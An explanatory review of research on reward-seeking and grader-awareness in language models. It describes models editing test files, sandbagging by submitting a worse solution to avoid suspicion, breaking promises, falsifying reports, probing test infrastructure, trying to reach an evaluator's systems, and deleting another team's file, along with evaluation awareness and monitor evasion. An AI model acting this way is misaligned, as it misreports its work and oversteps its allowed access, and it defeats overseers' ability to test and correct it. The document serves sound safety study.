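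The argument shows that a model can earn reward without pursuing it, but not that a capable model will. A language model is trained on a lot of text about machine learning, so it may already have a concept of a grader. If using that concept leads to slightly better scores, training strengthens its use, as it does any other useful computation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add that working out what the grader rewards raises reward in almost every training environment, while a habit like running to the right does so in only a few. More training on more environments should therefore favour reasoning about the grader.

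This reply accepts Turner's account of how reward works. The remaining dispute is whether particular models represent their grader and act on that representation. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and treat it as a matter of degree. Their definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding further modification. It also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may have a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without considering who checks them, and a reward-seeker may do honest work because it expects the grader to reward it.

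### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues asked a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy saved partway through training) for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to provoke such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but did what the grader appeared to reward in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes did this without mentioning a grader.

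Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one such test, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a trap and wrote the code the user preferred.

The team therefore changed what the models believed by training them further. A language model wrote thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers set in a world where the belief was true, and the model under study learned to predict them. The documents described what an authority preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied that behavior.

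Teaching a model only the grader's preference didn't work, because the model could conclude that everyone else shared it. One model, which the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and reasoned that the leadership must support EU law. The final method sets the grader against a second authority:

1. Choose two equivalent ways of writing code, such as building a list with a loop or with a comprehension, a one-line shorthand in the Python language.
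2. Train copy A on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
3. Train copy B on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is then

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy A − rate of comprehensions in copy B

If copy A uses comprehensions 70% of the time and copy B 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap near zero, however often it uses comprehensions, and a model that follows the leadership has a negative gap. When averaging over several styles, the team used log-odds instead of percentages, because a style that already appears 98% of the time can rise by only two points.

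The team trained each copy on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. They repeated the procedure for two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling, and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 retrained copies for each checkpoint.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which authority each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved this version towards users. Their explanation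 is plausible, but it makes a change in the gap more trustworthy than the size of any single gap.

### How the gap grew

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, all from before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority the grader was set against. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but inconsistent on longer programming exercises.

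The promise test goes beyond coding style. To start the task, the model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and leaders who demanded honesty. The other set described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who demanded finishing tasks at any cost.

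| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises was close to its rate before it had trained on any documents, and it mostly stopped breaking them once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave the same pattern.

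Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained to hack, using RLVR on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred style, comprehensions or loops, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the hacking versions had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

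### What could be wrong with the measurement

A gap of zero could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it hasn't absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues adjusted their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and models that could recall an implanted fact when asked didn't always use it during a task. More capable models might also notice that a belief was implanted. The method also assumes that training on millions of words about graders changes nothing else that matters, but the team did not compare the original and retrained models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

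The stories in the documents also differ in plausibility. An automated grader that likes comprehensions is easier to believe than a policy on quotation marks from OpenAI's executives. Højmark and colleagues accept that this could inflate a gap but argue that it can't explain growth between checkpoints, since every checkpoint trained on the same documents. It could explain some of the growth if later checkpoints were better at spotting an implausible story. But pairings without the grader, such as leadership against users, showed no comparable growth, which counts against this explanation.

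The trend comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. It also stops before safety training, so it doesn't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would have behaved.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of coding environments it uses to train its production models. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to hack in these environments also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. A model doesn't need to do any of this to pass a test by a trick, and sabotaging research is an unlikely way to win a grader's approval. So a flawed check can also leave a model with aims that don't fit any column of the table above.

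Anthropic then tried to repair the model with RLHF. The misbehaviour disappeared from casual chats but persisted on more complex tasks, as one would expect if human feedback corrects behaviour mainly in situations like those the raters judged.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this environment, worked better. The model can still hack and earn reward for it, and developers can still see which tests are weak, but the hacking leads to less of the wider misbehaviour.

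If the reward alone determined what a model came to pursue, permission to hack should make no difference, because the same trick earns the same reward. One explanation, which fits Turner's argument, is that training strengthens whatever produced the action. A model that hacks with permission is following an instruction, while one that hacks without it is doing something it has reason to think its developers don't want. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that its success is poorly understood. Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common fixes of this sort can hide the misbehaviour, so that it appears only when a prompt contains certain cues.

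### Grader-awareness in released models

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with most major models, and Anthropic's now cover models' awareness of graders. Højmark and colleagues collect several of these findings. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader-awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. On one task, Claude Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

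The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and that the distinction grew during training. Anthropic also tested cause and effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The changes in behaviour were mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders reward, and Anthropic found no serious increase in misbehaviour. The representation was also less active in ordinary use than in training.

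### Cheating rates in 2026

Outside testers mostly count cheating, which is easier to observe than a model's aims. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on an estimate. METR (2026) put the figure at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests.

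Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in hacking exercises that have strict rules about which systems a model may attack. Every model tested in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least sometimes. A Chinese news article by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. These are minimum figures, because an AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some.

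When asked afterwards, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. A configuration mistake made one exercise impossible to solve, and the model working on it ran code on an outside server to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and suspects that the details of each developer's training matter more. Rogero's survey of other benchmarks also reports mixed results on whether stronger models cheat more.

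The newest cheating rates are much lower for some developers. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same test, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

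### What a low rate can hide

The gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be chance, so some developers have evidently trained their models in ways that make them cheat much less on such tasks. The smaller differences are less informative. If Faisal's five repeats mean 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% means the model cheated in one run.

A low cheating rate on one test also doesn't show that cheating has fallen from a higher rate on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% come from different tasks with different definitions of cheating. Even on the same tasks, the wording of the instructions can change the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the prompt. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated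 more under the strict prompt, and the cheating that remained shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher writing as peralice put two Claude models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. One condition used the ordinary prompt, and the other added an opening sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

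| Model | Cheating with the ordinary prompt | Cheating when told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the ordinary prompt, the newer model cheated 23 points less than the older one. With the extra sentence, it cheated 46 points less, so a tester whose environment was obviously a benchmark would have seen twice the improvement. Nobody knows how much of the 23-point improvement came from Fable 5.2 inferring that it was in a test anyway.

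The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The sentence may also have hinted at what the task's author wanted, in which case a model that cared only about the task might respond to it too. Fable 5.2 looked almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other environments. But in some runs that seemed to be false alarms, it had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered to the result.

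*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In response, cheema objects that Anthropic's card hardly estimates how the model's behaviour would have differed without that awareness, which readers need to know to discount the other results.

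METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds a possible early sign of this. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol said far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, which could mean that it noticed less or that it mentioned it less. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle the question, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's systems.

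### Whether the source makes a difference

The best-known failure linked to human approval is sycophancy, as in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, while most of the evidence of grader-awareness comes from coding agents trained to pass tests. These are different kinds of observation, so they don't show that human raters teach models to please and automated checks teach them to game the check. Sycophancy is a behaviour that a model can show out of habit, without representing a rater at all, whereas grader-awareness is a representation that may or may not affect behaviour. A fair comparison would require testing whether a sycophantic model flatters less when it believes that raters dislike flattery.

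Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, while a coding model trained with RLVR may be most aware of it in coding environments. They did not compare two such models. Awareness may be greater in coding, though, because test files, pass counts and grading scripts are often in plain view of a coding agent, while nothing in an ordinary chat identifies the rater or the reward model. The relevant difference may therefore be how visible the grader is, since a human reviewer's checklist could sit in the project folder and an automated answer checker could be hidden from the model.

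Task length is another possible cause. Coding agents act many times before they are graded, so they have time to search for the grader. Long projects graded by people would give them the same chance.

None of these studies changed only the source of reward and then measured what the model pursued. Redwood compared its models with their untrained originals, not with versions trained on human verdicts. Yin and colleagues swapped a checker for a reward model while keeping the prompts and the algorithm fixed, but they measured ability. The missing experiment would train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks, with the same tools and number of steps, rewarding one copy with a test suite and the other with a reward model fitted to human verdicts. Measuring the grader gap before and after training would show whether it grew faster under either source. The documents would need to describe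 each copy's own grader, because a model that had learned to please human reviewers might not respond to a story about automated tests.
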